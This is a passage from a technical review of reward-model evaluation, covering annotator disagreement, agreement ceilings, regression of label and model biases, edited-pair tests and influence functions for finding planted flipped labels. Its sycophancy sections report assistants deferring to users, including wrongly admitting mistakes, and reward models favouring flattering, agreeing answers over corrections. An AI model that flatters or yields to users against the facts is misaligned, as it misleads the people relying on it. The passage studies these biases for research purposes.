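Jha calls the 9.2% a floor, since pairs with unanimous groups are probably easier than the rest. Whether it is a floor depends on how one treats the split groups. Across all 10,461 pairs, the share with opposite winners is 29.8% if ties are broken in favour of the first response and 2.5% if every split counts as a tie. Most of that difference comes from the rule rather than the annotators.

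It's also unclear how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise. Suppose all four annotators came from the same population, in which each person picks the more popular response 65% of the time, calls a tie 20% of the time and picks the other response 15% of the time. The results would look much like Jha's:

| | One population (hypothetical) | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in a group disagree | 51.5% | 50.1% of expert pairs |
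| Both groups are unanimous | 23.5% | 27.6% |
| Unanimous groups give different labels | 23.2% | 23.6% |
| Unanimous groups name opposite winners | 8.1% | 9.2% |

Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this isn't a full model of the data. But it shows that ordinary inconsistency between individuals could produce most of the divergence, even if experts and crowd workers had the same standards. Randomly reassigning the four annotators to two groups and recalculating the figures would give a proper baseline.

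Some evidence points to a real difference between the groups. Jha had three open-weight language models judge a sample of the pairs, and all three agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. If the groups had been interchangeable, the models should have agreed with both about equally. Jha suggests that the models' training data may have come mostly from crowd workers, but couldn't test this.

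This would bias an audit that used AI judges in place of experts towards the labels it was supposed to check. The judges were also inconsistent. Swapping the order of the responses reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs. When Jha changed only the format in which one judge gave its answer, its verdicts matched the earlier ones just 47.2% of the time.

### An unchanged ranking

Despite this disagreement, expert and crowd labels ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order, and the MT-Bench ranking didn't change either. A model's win rate averages over thousands of comparisons, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel out.

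Jha argues that this was partly luck. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. Two models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one model changed position in 28% of the samples. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the chance of a change would be 86%, and with twenty models a change would be almost certain.

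Even a ranking that never changed would be little evidence that the individual labels are correct. Errors cancelling out doesn't help a team that uses labels one at a time, for example to check an AI judge or to decide which pairs need a second opinion. Jha expects reward model training to suffer too, but tested only the judges. The effect on training should depend on whether the errors are random or systematic.

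### Disagreement that the scores don't show

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first appeared in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already examined why MultiPref's annotators disagree. They also studied HelpSteer2 and released its individual ratings, which had previously been public only in aggregated form. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was strong. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

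The researchers then sorted samples of these pairs by cause. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a prompt asking whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of disagreements. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24% respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotator mistakes. The categories are somewhat subjective, since the researchers' agreement with each other on the causes had a kappa of just under 0.6.

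A reward model should give a small margin to a pair that divides people. Zhang and colleagues tested this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a strongly divisive pair gets a smaller margin than a pair on which annotators agree. A model whose margins carry no information about disagreement would score 0.5.

| Reward model, tested on MultiPref | Accuracy | AUROC for divisive pairs |
|---|---|---|
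| Bradley–Terry, majority labels (8 billion parameters) | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| Bradley–Terry, every annotator's label (8 billion) | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| Skywork (27 billion) | 65.1% | 0.494 |
| Nemotron (70 billion) | 63.8% | 0.400 |
| Mean and variance for each response (8 billion) | 66.4% | 0.615 |

All the single-score models, including the one trained on every annotator's label, did slightly worse than chance. This is surprising, because the Bradley–Terry loss on an evenly split pair is lowest when the margin is zero. A likely explanation is that responses that strongly divide people also tend to differ a lot, for example in length, and a model that has learned an average preference for one style gives such pairs a wide margin. To do better, the model would have to detect from the text that a pair is divisive.

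The last model in the table outputs an average score and a variance for each response. It was as accurate as the others and better at detecting disagreement, though still far from reliable. The larger single-score models had no such advantage, so output format and training method seem to limit detection more than size does. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the full distribution of annotators' ratings did better still, with an AUROC of 0.648.

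AI judges have the same weakness. The judge Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. In later work, Jha measures differences between groups of annotators. Jha also cites 2026 work by Xu and Jurgens, who treat disagreement as information, and by Bonagiri and colleagues, who model individual annotators' confusions when combining their labels.

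### Does discussion find the truth or only a consensus?

Teams can often raise agreement among annotators without hiring different people. In pilot rounds for Multimodal RewardBench, all three annotators agreed in 61% of cases on whether a response was correct. Agreement rose to 75% after Yasunaga and colleagues told annotators to look for omissions as well as errors but to count only major ones. If each response has one right verdict and annotators make mistakes independently, each person's error rate fell from about 15% to 9%.

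The instructions may also have changed what the right answer was. Some annotators in the pilot had questioned whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, which was unclear from the picture. Under the new instructions, annotators were to ignore such points. People who answer a narrower question will agree more often, even if they are no better at spotting errors. That can still be an improvement if the narrower question is the one the team cares about.

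Experts can also find faults that an automatic check against the known answer misses. Yasunaga and colleagues had experts review responses to questions on mathematics and specialist knowledge. The experts rejected 40% of the responses that had reached the right final answer, because the reasoning was flawed.

For *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three annotators with PhD-level training rank long research reports written by AI systems. The annotators' agreement was 63% at first and about 85% after they discussed the cases on which they differed. The team discarded cases that the annotators still couldn't settle.

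Some of that gain could come from people noticing things they had missed, but it could also come from a confident annotator persuading the others, or from people giving way to finish the job. We can't tell these explanations apart from the 85% figure, because it measures agreement among the people who took part in the discussion. A better test is whether experts who didn't take part also find the new labels more convincing.

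In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then split into two pairs, discussed their differences and revised their scores. The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
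|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, discussion didn't make the researchers' preferences more convincing to outsiders. Agreement rose only for judgements the researcher was strongly confident in, from 59% to 68%, and there were just 65 comparisons of that kind after the discussions. The rise is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Baig and colleagues also averaged the two partners' original scores, which gave 57%. If the rise to 68% is real, it came from the exchange of reasons and not just from combining two opinions.

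Discussion could resolve only some of the disagreements in the transcripts. Baig and colleagues had an AI model classify 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% a researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which discussion can correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique would perform, which only an experiment could settle. In 21% the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility, and agreeing on those weights would mean compromising rather than discovering a correct answer.

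The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was highly confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these labels. A more common method gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs because it requires one person to have scored both proposals. The best language model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels.

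Careful experts with enough time might have given different labels. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the time they spent discussing it. Another reader pointed out that the models had no chance to discuss their judgements. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other.

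### Reasons as well as verdicts

When experts explain their choices, a team can also see why a model disagrees with them. Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong verdicts from three large language models that had judged the research reports without the scoring rubric. In 63.5% of them, the model had used criteria that weren't in the rubric, such as how recent the sources were. Giving the model the rubric is an obvious thing to try before attributing the errors to limited capacity.

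Only 7.7% of the wrong verdicts came from gaps in knowledge. In one of these, two models judged the box-office takings of the Chinese film *Nezha 2* to be invented, because they lacked information about the film's record and misread the Chinese unit *yi* (100 million) as a billion. This is closer to a capacity error, since better labels for other reports probably wouldn't fix it.

TASTE instructed the researchers to judge each proposal on its merits, not on how well it answered the question that had prompted it. The models received the same instructions but often did not follow them. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models rose by an average of 17 points on pairs of proposals prompted by the same question. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the models were evidently already able to make some of these judgements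 correctly.

### Is annotator agreement a ceiling?

When two annotators disagree about a pair with one right answer, only one of them is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, 75% agreement implies an error rate of about 15%, and 60% agreement implies about 28%. People often confuse disagreements with errors and treat the agreement rate as the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, makes a related mistake, writing that at least 25% of labels must be noise because annotators in earlier studies agreed 60–75% of the time.

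The agreement rate isn't a ceiling on measured accuracy either. Let c be the probability that two annotators agree on a pair, averaged over the test set. The accuracy M of the best possible model against a single annotator's labels satisfies

c ≤ M ≤ (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2.

As with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, the exact ceiling depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. It is never lower than the agreement rate, and with 63% agreement it is between 63% and 75.5%.

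A model can also be more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. Suppose every annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators then agree on 68% of pairs. A model that learns the majority's choice from enough labels is right every time, but it agrees with any one annotator on only 80% of pairs. When a model agrees with individual annotators much more often than they agree with each other, that is a sign that it has averaged out their individual mistakes.

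But the same score can come from a shared bias. Suppose that on a fifth of the pairs, annotators favour the wrong response 80% of the time, perhaps because it is longer. Two annotators still agree on 68% of pairs, and a model that predicts the majority's choice still scores 80% against their labels, but it is now wrong on a fifth of the pairs. As in the earlier example of labellers who prefer longer responses, a perfect model would score lower, at 68%. A team can't tell which situation it is in from the agreement rate or the model's score, so it needs judgements from people who don't share the bias.

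DeepResearch RewardBench shows that a model can pass the supposed ceiling. The annotators' initial agreement was 63%, but seven of the language models chose the labelled winner in 75% to 92% of pairs. This doesn't prove that the models judge reports better than people with PhDs, because AI judges produced the original labels and the annotators removed cases where they completely disagreed with those judges. Liu and colleagues note that the two main judges weren't among the models tested, although GPT-4.1, which had the highest score on pairs, had helped to score some of the reports early on. Mistakes shared by the judges and the tested models could also have raised the scores.

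### When experts split

On some pairs, experts still disagree after reading carefully and hearing each other's reasons. An audit can't determine whether the reward model chose correctly on those pairs, because there is no reference judgement for comparison. Suppose that in the earlier example, the experts split evenly on 60 of the 675 pairs counted as correct for both the model and the label, and on 40 of the 150 counted as model errors. The model's accuracy is then anywhere from 71.5% to 81.5%, depending on how one counts the undecided pairs. Dropping them would give a single figure, but only for the pairs on which experts agree.

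Asking more experts can show whether a split among a few labellers reflects a real division in the profession. Three experts will split two to one on 75% of pairs that divide the profession evenly, but also on 48% of pairs on which four in five experts would agree. A two-to-one vote is therefore weak evidence that the profession is closely divided. With more votes, a team can estimate what share of experts prefer each response and check whether the reward model's margin matches that share.

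If experts really are evenly divided over which of two responses is better, more votes won't settle the question. The team can decide whose preferences the model should follow, or accept either response. Until it does, the model's choices on such pairs can't count as evidence of a capacity limit or of flawed labels.

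## Is a bias already in the labels, or did the reward model add it?

If experts find that a reward model overrates long answers, its developers still need to find out where that preference came from. The model may have learned it from the labels, exaggerated a mild preference in them, or acquired one they never contained, as happened when Wu randomly flipped half the labels. Regression helps separate these cases by estimating how much each feature of a response contributes to the labels and to the model's scores.

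### Comparing the coefficients

1. Take pairs from the same source as the training data, but not ones the model trained on. A model can match its training labels by memorising them.
2. Record how the two responses differ on each feature. For length, write +1 if response A is longer, −1 if B is longer and 0 if they are equal. Do the same for formatting, agreement with the user and correctness.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from these differences: P(label favours A) = σ(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).
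4. Fit the same features to the reward model's preferences on the same pairs.
5. Compare the two sets of coefficients.

The fourth step can go wrong if it uses the model's choices instead of its margins. Suppose the labels favour the longer of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time. A model that learns this perfectly gives the longer response a margin of 0.41 and so chooses it every time, which makes its choices look far more biased than the labels. Using the margins avoids this problem. In the Bradley–Terry model, a margin is the log-odds of a preference, so a linear regression of the margins on the features gives coefficients on the same scale as the labels' coefficients.

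The numbers in this example are invented:

| Feature | Experts | Labels | Reward model, same pairs | Reward model, new kinds of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Longer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agrees with the user | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uses lists | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The reward model favours agreement exactly as much as the labels do, so that bias likely came from the labels. The model's length coefficient is 0.8 higher than the experts'. The labels account for 0.3 of that difference, and the model added the other 0.5. The model's preference for lists appears only on new kinds of response, which suggests a gap in the training data's coverage, but experts would need to judge those responses too, because lists may really improve them.

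The extra weight on length changes some rankings. When the longer response is wrong and the shorter one is right, the labels rank the shorter one higher (0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6), but the model ranks the longer one higher (0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2).

A capacity limit can produce this kind of exaggeration. Suppose a model can't detect correctness. Only the longer response is correct in half of the pairs, only the shorter one is correct in a tenth, and both or neither are correct in the rest. If the responses are otherwise equal, the label coefficients above imply that labellers choose the longer response 68% of the time. The model fits these labels best by giving the longer response a margin of about 0.7 in every pair, instead of 0.4, because length helps predict which response is correct.

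Too little training can have the same effect. In the WorldPM models, the exaggerated preference for length shrank with both model size and training data, so repeating the regression at several sizes and amounts of data can help identify the cause. In the table, the coefficient for length is higher in the reward model than in the labels, and the one for correctness is lower. Overconfidence alone would not explain this, because it would multiply every coefficient by the same factor.

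Testing for a bias on a rare feature requires many pairs. If the feature differs in only 200 of 2,000 pairs, its coefficient in the label regression has a standard error of about 0.14, so a gap of 0.2 between the label and model coefficients would be weak evidence of a real difference.

### Sycophancy in the labels

The best-known regression of preference labels concerns sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that five AI assistants of the time often deferred to users. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. The paper then examined whether human preference data encouraged this behaviour.

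"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, while a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data was about 72% accurate. This suggests that the large model's accuracy on these labels owed little to anything subtler than these features, although the regression relied on GPT-4 for the hard part, which was measuring them.

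Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of preference, and truthful responses also had an advantage. The effects were modest, with no feature changing the probability of a preference by more than about six percentage points (a coefficient of about 0.24). Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sixth of the data left out each time, and again with individual features hidden. Agreement still ranked near the top, though assertiveness sometimes ranked above it.

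This analysis covers only the labels, because the researchers didn't regress a reward model's scores on the same pairs. They did test Claude 2's preference model, which was trained partly on this data, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic response that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

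That similarity is consistent with a bias inherited from the labels. But each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 according to another preference model, and the truthful responses were not selected this way. This selection probably gave the sycophantic responses a greater advantage with the preference model than with people.

Another result counts against a capacity limit. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, the same preference model selected less sycophantic responses, so it could evidently detect some of the sycophancy it otherwise rewarded.

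Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how the bias passes from labels to scores. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they consider pairs of responses, one agreeing with the user and one correcting the user. If B is the average log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing response, then with unlimited data and capacity, and labels that fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing responses score B higher on average than correcting ones.

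B can be negative even if labellers usually prefer agreement. If they choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs and 5% of the time in the rest, B is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so the model favours correction on average.

For an imperfect model, Shapira and colleagues prove that

average score gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error in the model's predicted probabilities on these pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If B is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, an average error of two percentage points still guarantees a gap of at least 0.28 in favour of agreement. With an error of five points, the bound no longer guarantees that the model favours agreement at all.

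Shapira and colleagues also generated 128 responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. Half of the responses agreed with the user and half corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves and not from a failure of reward modelling. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the theory assumes there are no capacity errors and the experiment didn't measure the labels. A reward model might also favour a wrong answer because it hasn't learned the right one. Scoring plain versions of both answers without the user's opinion in the prompt would help distinguish this from a preference for agreement, because the wrong answer would still score higher if the cause were a gap in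 knowledge.

Preference labels may not be the only source of sycophancy in assistants. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The tendency to give up an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, so an assistant could learn to give way before a reward model is used. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning.

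### SEAL

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applied regression to reward model scores. It compared two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters. The first was trained on three datasets covering web-based question answering, summaries and synthetic instructions. The second was trained on those three and HH-RLHF, so the comparison shows what the HH-RLHF labels changed.

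GPT-4 Turbo marked every response in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were target features, which developers want the reward model to learn: helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which it might learn by accident. A feature's imprint is its coefficient β in the regression

score = α + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + error,

where each t is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α is a separate constant for each prompt.

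The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The models' scores cover similar ranges, about 14 and 15 points, so a difference in scale probably doesn't explain these changes. The preference for eloquence existed before the HH-RLHF training, so those labels can't have created it.

Revel and colleagues define alignment resistance as the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. It fell from 43% to 26% with the HH-RLHF training. They also checked whether GPT-4 Turbo's helpfulness and harmlessness marks supported the human label:

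| Reward model's choice before and after HH-RLHF training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the label both times | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Matched only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Matched neither time | 18% | 34% |

Where the reward model contradicted the label both times, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. Resistance was also more common when the rejected response had desirable features or the chosen one had undesirable features. Both findings suggest that some resistance is a correct response to bad labels. But GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the responses in 73% of pairs, so the agreement rates appear to be based on only the other 27%. The two language models may also share preferences that people don't have.

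For the last measure, alignment robustness, a small language model reworded 1% of the pairs, with instructions to keep the meaning the same. The reward model's agreement with the labels fell by three percentage points, to 71%. Among pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness marks hadn't changed, only sentiment had a significant effect. The odds of a new error were 1.13 times as high when the chosen response became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected one became more positive.

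The results for eloquence and sentiment are less reliable than those for harmlessness. An appendix to the *SEAL* preprint (2024) describes a check in which two smaller language models rated a sample of the same responses. Their ratings largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness but agreed poorly on sentiment and eloquence, in some cases showing no correlation.

SEAL also doesn't regress the labels on the 19 features, though the data to do so already exists. Without that regression, we can't tell whether the harmlessness imprint of 2.09 is stronger or weaker than the labels justify.

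### Changing one feature at a time

In a regression, a feature can get credit for the effect of something else that tends to accompany it. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by editing a response to change one feature and scoring both versions. Anything the edit leaves unchanged can't explain the difference in score.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Because the same model wrote both versions, its general writing style doesn't affect the comparison. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored it. All four had trained on the same Skywork data, so the researchers also examined 2,500 of the training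 labels.

The features differed in how far the models departed from people's judgements:

- **Lists.** When only one response in a training pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. People also liked lists in the edited pairs, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these. The preference was in the labels, and may be reasonable.
- **Jargon.** Annotators chose the response with more jargon 54.4% of the time, but the reward models contradicted the human majority on more than half of the edited pairs.
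- **Sycophancy.** The reward models favoured flattering versions about as often as people did. Three AI judges that the researchers also tested chose them about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

On the edited pairs, the correlation between a feature and a preference, averaged over the five features, was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models amplify subtle patterns in their training data. That may be true, but the correlations are with the model's choices and don't measure the size of its margins. A model that accurately learned a 54.4% preference for jargon would give it a margin of only 0.18, yet would still choose the response with jargon whenever the two were otherwise equal. The average margin on the edited pairs would show how much the model had added to the bias in the labels. The edited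 responses may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case a coverage gap is part of the cause.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on extra pairs in which the rejected response exaggerated a feature such as jargon or length. Disagreement with people fell by 17.1 points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, with almost no change on RewardBench. A capacity limit is therefore unlikely to explain these two biases, because the same models learned to judge both features better. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose by about four or five points for lists and sycophancy, where the models had been no more biased than people.

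An edit rarely changes only the intended feature. In the paper's example, an edit that lengthens an answer about the benefits of exercise also adds advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day and replaces "stress" with "cortisol levels", so it changes the information and the jargon as well as the length. An edited pair also shows only how the reward model behaves. To learn whether the labels are responsible, researchers need the original annotators, or people like them, to judge the same pair.

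### When is a preference for length an error?

Early work established that reward models favour longer responses before there was a good way to measure how much of this bias came from the labels and how much from the model. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found strong correlations between score and length on three datasets, covering long-form answers, technical questions and multi-turn conversations. These correlations don't show whether the model reproduced a length bias in the labels or exaggerated it.

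The labels provide a rough benchmark for length bias. If they favour the longer response 56% to 63% of the time, as in the open datasets mentioned earlier, a model that used only length should score that response 0.24 to 0.53 higher. If a reward model gives a much larger margin to a longer response with no other advantage, it has probably added to the bias. Influence scores can help look for the training pairs responsible.

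When a reward model and its labels both favor longer answers, the preference may or may not be a mistake, because longer answers are sometimes better. Experts can check by judging two kinds of edit, one that adds padding and one that adds relevant detail. A model that rewards only the detail has a reasonable preference, even if its scores rise with length overall. If the model and the original annotators both reward padding too, the bias is in the labels.

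The right length also depends on the question. Suppose the labels have a length coefficient of 0.8 on requests for explanations and 0 on yes-or-no questions, and the two are equally common. A model with a coefficient of 0.4 on both would match the labels on average but be wrong on each type. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) avoids this by grouping responses by topic and measuring each feature's effect within each group. It keeps only effects with the same sign in two separate halves of the data, which removes some chance findings.

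### What the regression misses

Researchers usually choose the features in advance and may overlook important ones. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues instead trained a network to find recurring differences between responses, and had a language model describe them. Across seven datasets, about four active features per pair captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the labels. The remaining third came from things the features missed. An omitted feature that correlates with length will distort the length coefficient, and the distortion can differ between the labels and the model.

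Some features also matter only in combination, and a regression with one coefficient per feature would miss these effects. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that sentiment and politeness had almost no correlation with human preferences on their own, but combining features like these with a language model's reading of the text improved predictions.

Closely related features cause the opposite problem, because the regression can't separate their effects. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues merged agreement with the user's stated beliefs and agreement with their implied beliefs into one feature. Revel and colleagues dropped any feature if the others explained more than 80% of its variation. At 80%, the standard error of a feature's coefficient is about 2.2 times as large as it would be if the feature were unrelated to the others.

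Language models usually measure the features, and their mistakes can bias the comparison. If GPT-4 and the reward model both favor confident wrong answers, GPT-4 will mark those answers as correct, and the reward model will seem to reward correctness more than it does. For sycophancy, it's also unclear whether the measurements capture the right thing. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on the subject doesn't test whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

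Finally, labels provide no direct evidence of a preference for a feature if the two responses in a pair never differ in it. Movva and colleagues found that responses in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, often differed in whether they engaged with a controversial question. In Community Alignment, a dataset collected with the same instructions to annotators, responses differed more in the topics and values they discussed. If both responses in every pair engage with the question, no regression can estimate how much annotators dislike refusals. A reward model trained only on those pairs will still score refusals, but any preference in those scores will have come from pretraining or from generalising beyond the labels.

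## Can errors be traced to particular training pairs?

A regression can show that labels favour longer responses on average, but it doesn't identify which training pairs led the reward model to do the same. Data attribution methods try to find those pairs by estimating how the model would have differed if a given pair had been given more weight, given less weight, or removed. If a small group of pairs caused an error, experts can check those labels first instead of auditing a random sample.

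The obvious way to measure a training pair's effect is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for each of 15,000 pairs would take 15,000 training runs, so researchers usually estimate the effects from a single trained model. The best-known estimate is the influence score, which comes from a 1970s technique for finding data points that distort a statistical model.

### Reweighting one pair

Let θ be the reward model's parameters and ℓₖ(θ) the loss on training pair k. Training looks for the θ that minimises L(θ), the average loss over all n pairs. Now give pair k a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + εℓₖ(θ). At the new minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

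∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓₖ(θ) = 0.

The gradient ∇ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H(dθ/dε) + ∇ℓₖ = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The parameters therefore move at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓₖ.

Let V be the loss on a validation set of pairs with trusted labels. By the chain rule, the influence score of pair k is

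dV/dε = −∇Vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ.

A pair looks harmful if its score is positive, meaning that giving it more weight would raise the validation loss, and helpful if its score is negative. Some papers use the opposite sign. Removing a pair means setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in validation loss is the score divided by −n.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how tightly the other pairs already constrain each parameter. If only one pair in a hundred contains sarcasm, the loss curves very little along a parameter for sarcasm, so one more sarcastic pair can move that parameter a long way.

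Suppose a reward model has a single parameter, w, which it adds to the score of the longer response. It trains on ten pairs, and the labels favour the longer response in seven. The best fit has σ(w) = 0.7, so w is 0.85 and H is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The gradient of the loss is −0.3 for each of the seven pairs and +0.7 for each of the other three. The validation set is one pair in which experts prefer the shorter response. Its loss is 1.20 and its gradient is +0.7. The influence scores are

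- −0.7 × (1/0.21) × (−0.3) = +1.00 for a label favouring the longer response
- −0.7 × (1/0.21) × 0.7 = −2.33 for a label favouring the shorter one.

These scores predict that removing one of the seven pairs would lower the validation loss by 0.10. Retraining on the remaining nine pairs lowers it by 0.105. For one of the other three pairs, the scores predict that the loss would rise by 0.23, and it actually rises by 0.30. This second prediction is less accurate because the larger change takes the model further from the point where the slopes were calculated.

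All seven pairs get the same score, even if the longer response was better in five of them. An influence score estimates a label's effect on the validation loss, not the probability that the label is wrong.

### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. Even low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices, can leave about 42 million parameters to train in an eight-billion-parameter model. The Hessian would then have 1.8 × 10¹⁵ entries and take about seven petabytes to store, and it would still need to be inverted.

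Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid building the matrix by making four approximations:

1. Replace the second derivatives with products of first derivatives. If g is the gradient for one example, the average of ggᵀ over the examples stands in for H. This works for losses that are negative log-probabilities, including the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. Add a small constant λ to the diagonal, which is known as damping. Without it the matrix has no inverse, because 15,000 examples can't determine 42 million directions.
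3. Treat each layer of the network separately.
4. Average the inverses instead of inverting the average.

The last step saves the most work, because the inverse for a single example has a simple formula:

(ggᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)(I − ggᵀ / (λ + gᵀg)),

where I is the identity matrix. The whole calculation then needs only dot products between gradients. But the swap introduces an error. For the numbers 1 and 3, the inverse of the average is 0.50 and the average of the inverses is 0.67. Kwon and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, which is why they recommend the method for LoRA.

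Other approximations can handle larger models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes calculations for language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Storage is another obstacle. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied DataInf to reward models whose gradients took up 160 megabytes per pair, or 15.6 terabytes for 100,000 pairs. They shuffled the entries of each gradient, multiplied each entry by a random +1 or −1, grouped the entries into 65,536 bins and kept only each bin's total. This cut each gradient to 256 kilobytes. Using the same shuffle and signs for every gradient approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, because the cross-terms cancel on average. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, but calculating the influence scores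 then took only 92 seconds, so trying another validation set takes little extra time.

### Looking for flipped labels

Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores could find biased labels they had planted. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. For the length test, they set the label to favour the longer response in a random fifth of the pairs, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For the sycophancy test, they reversed 4.17% of labels, chosen using ratings from two language models.

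The validation sets contained labels with the opposite tendency. Annotators had preferred the shorter response in 2,629 pairs and the less sycophantic one in 171. Min and colleagues measured detection by AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the probability that a flipped pair gets a higher influence score than an unflipped one. The AUC was 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while simpler detectors based on the reward model's outputs or internal activations scored about 0.6 or less. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence scores also detected more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

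Even with an AUC of 0.8, finding flipped labels takes a lot of checking when they are rare. To catch 80% of the 984 labels flipped for length, a team would have to flag about 5,500 pairs, and six in seven of those would be false alarms. To catch 80% of the labels flipped for sycophancy, it would have to flag more than half the dataset. Some of the false alarms are probably mistakes by the original annotators, so these figures somewhat understate the method's usefulness.

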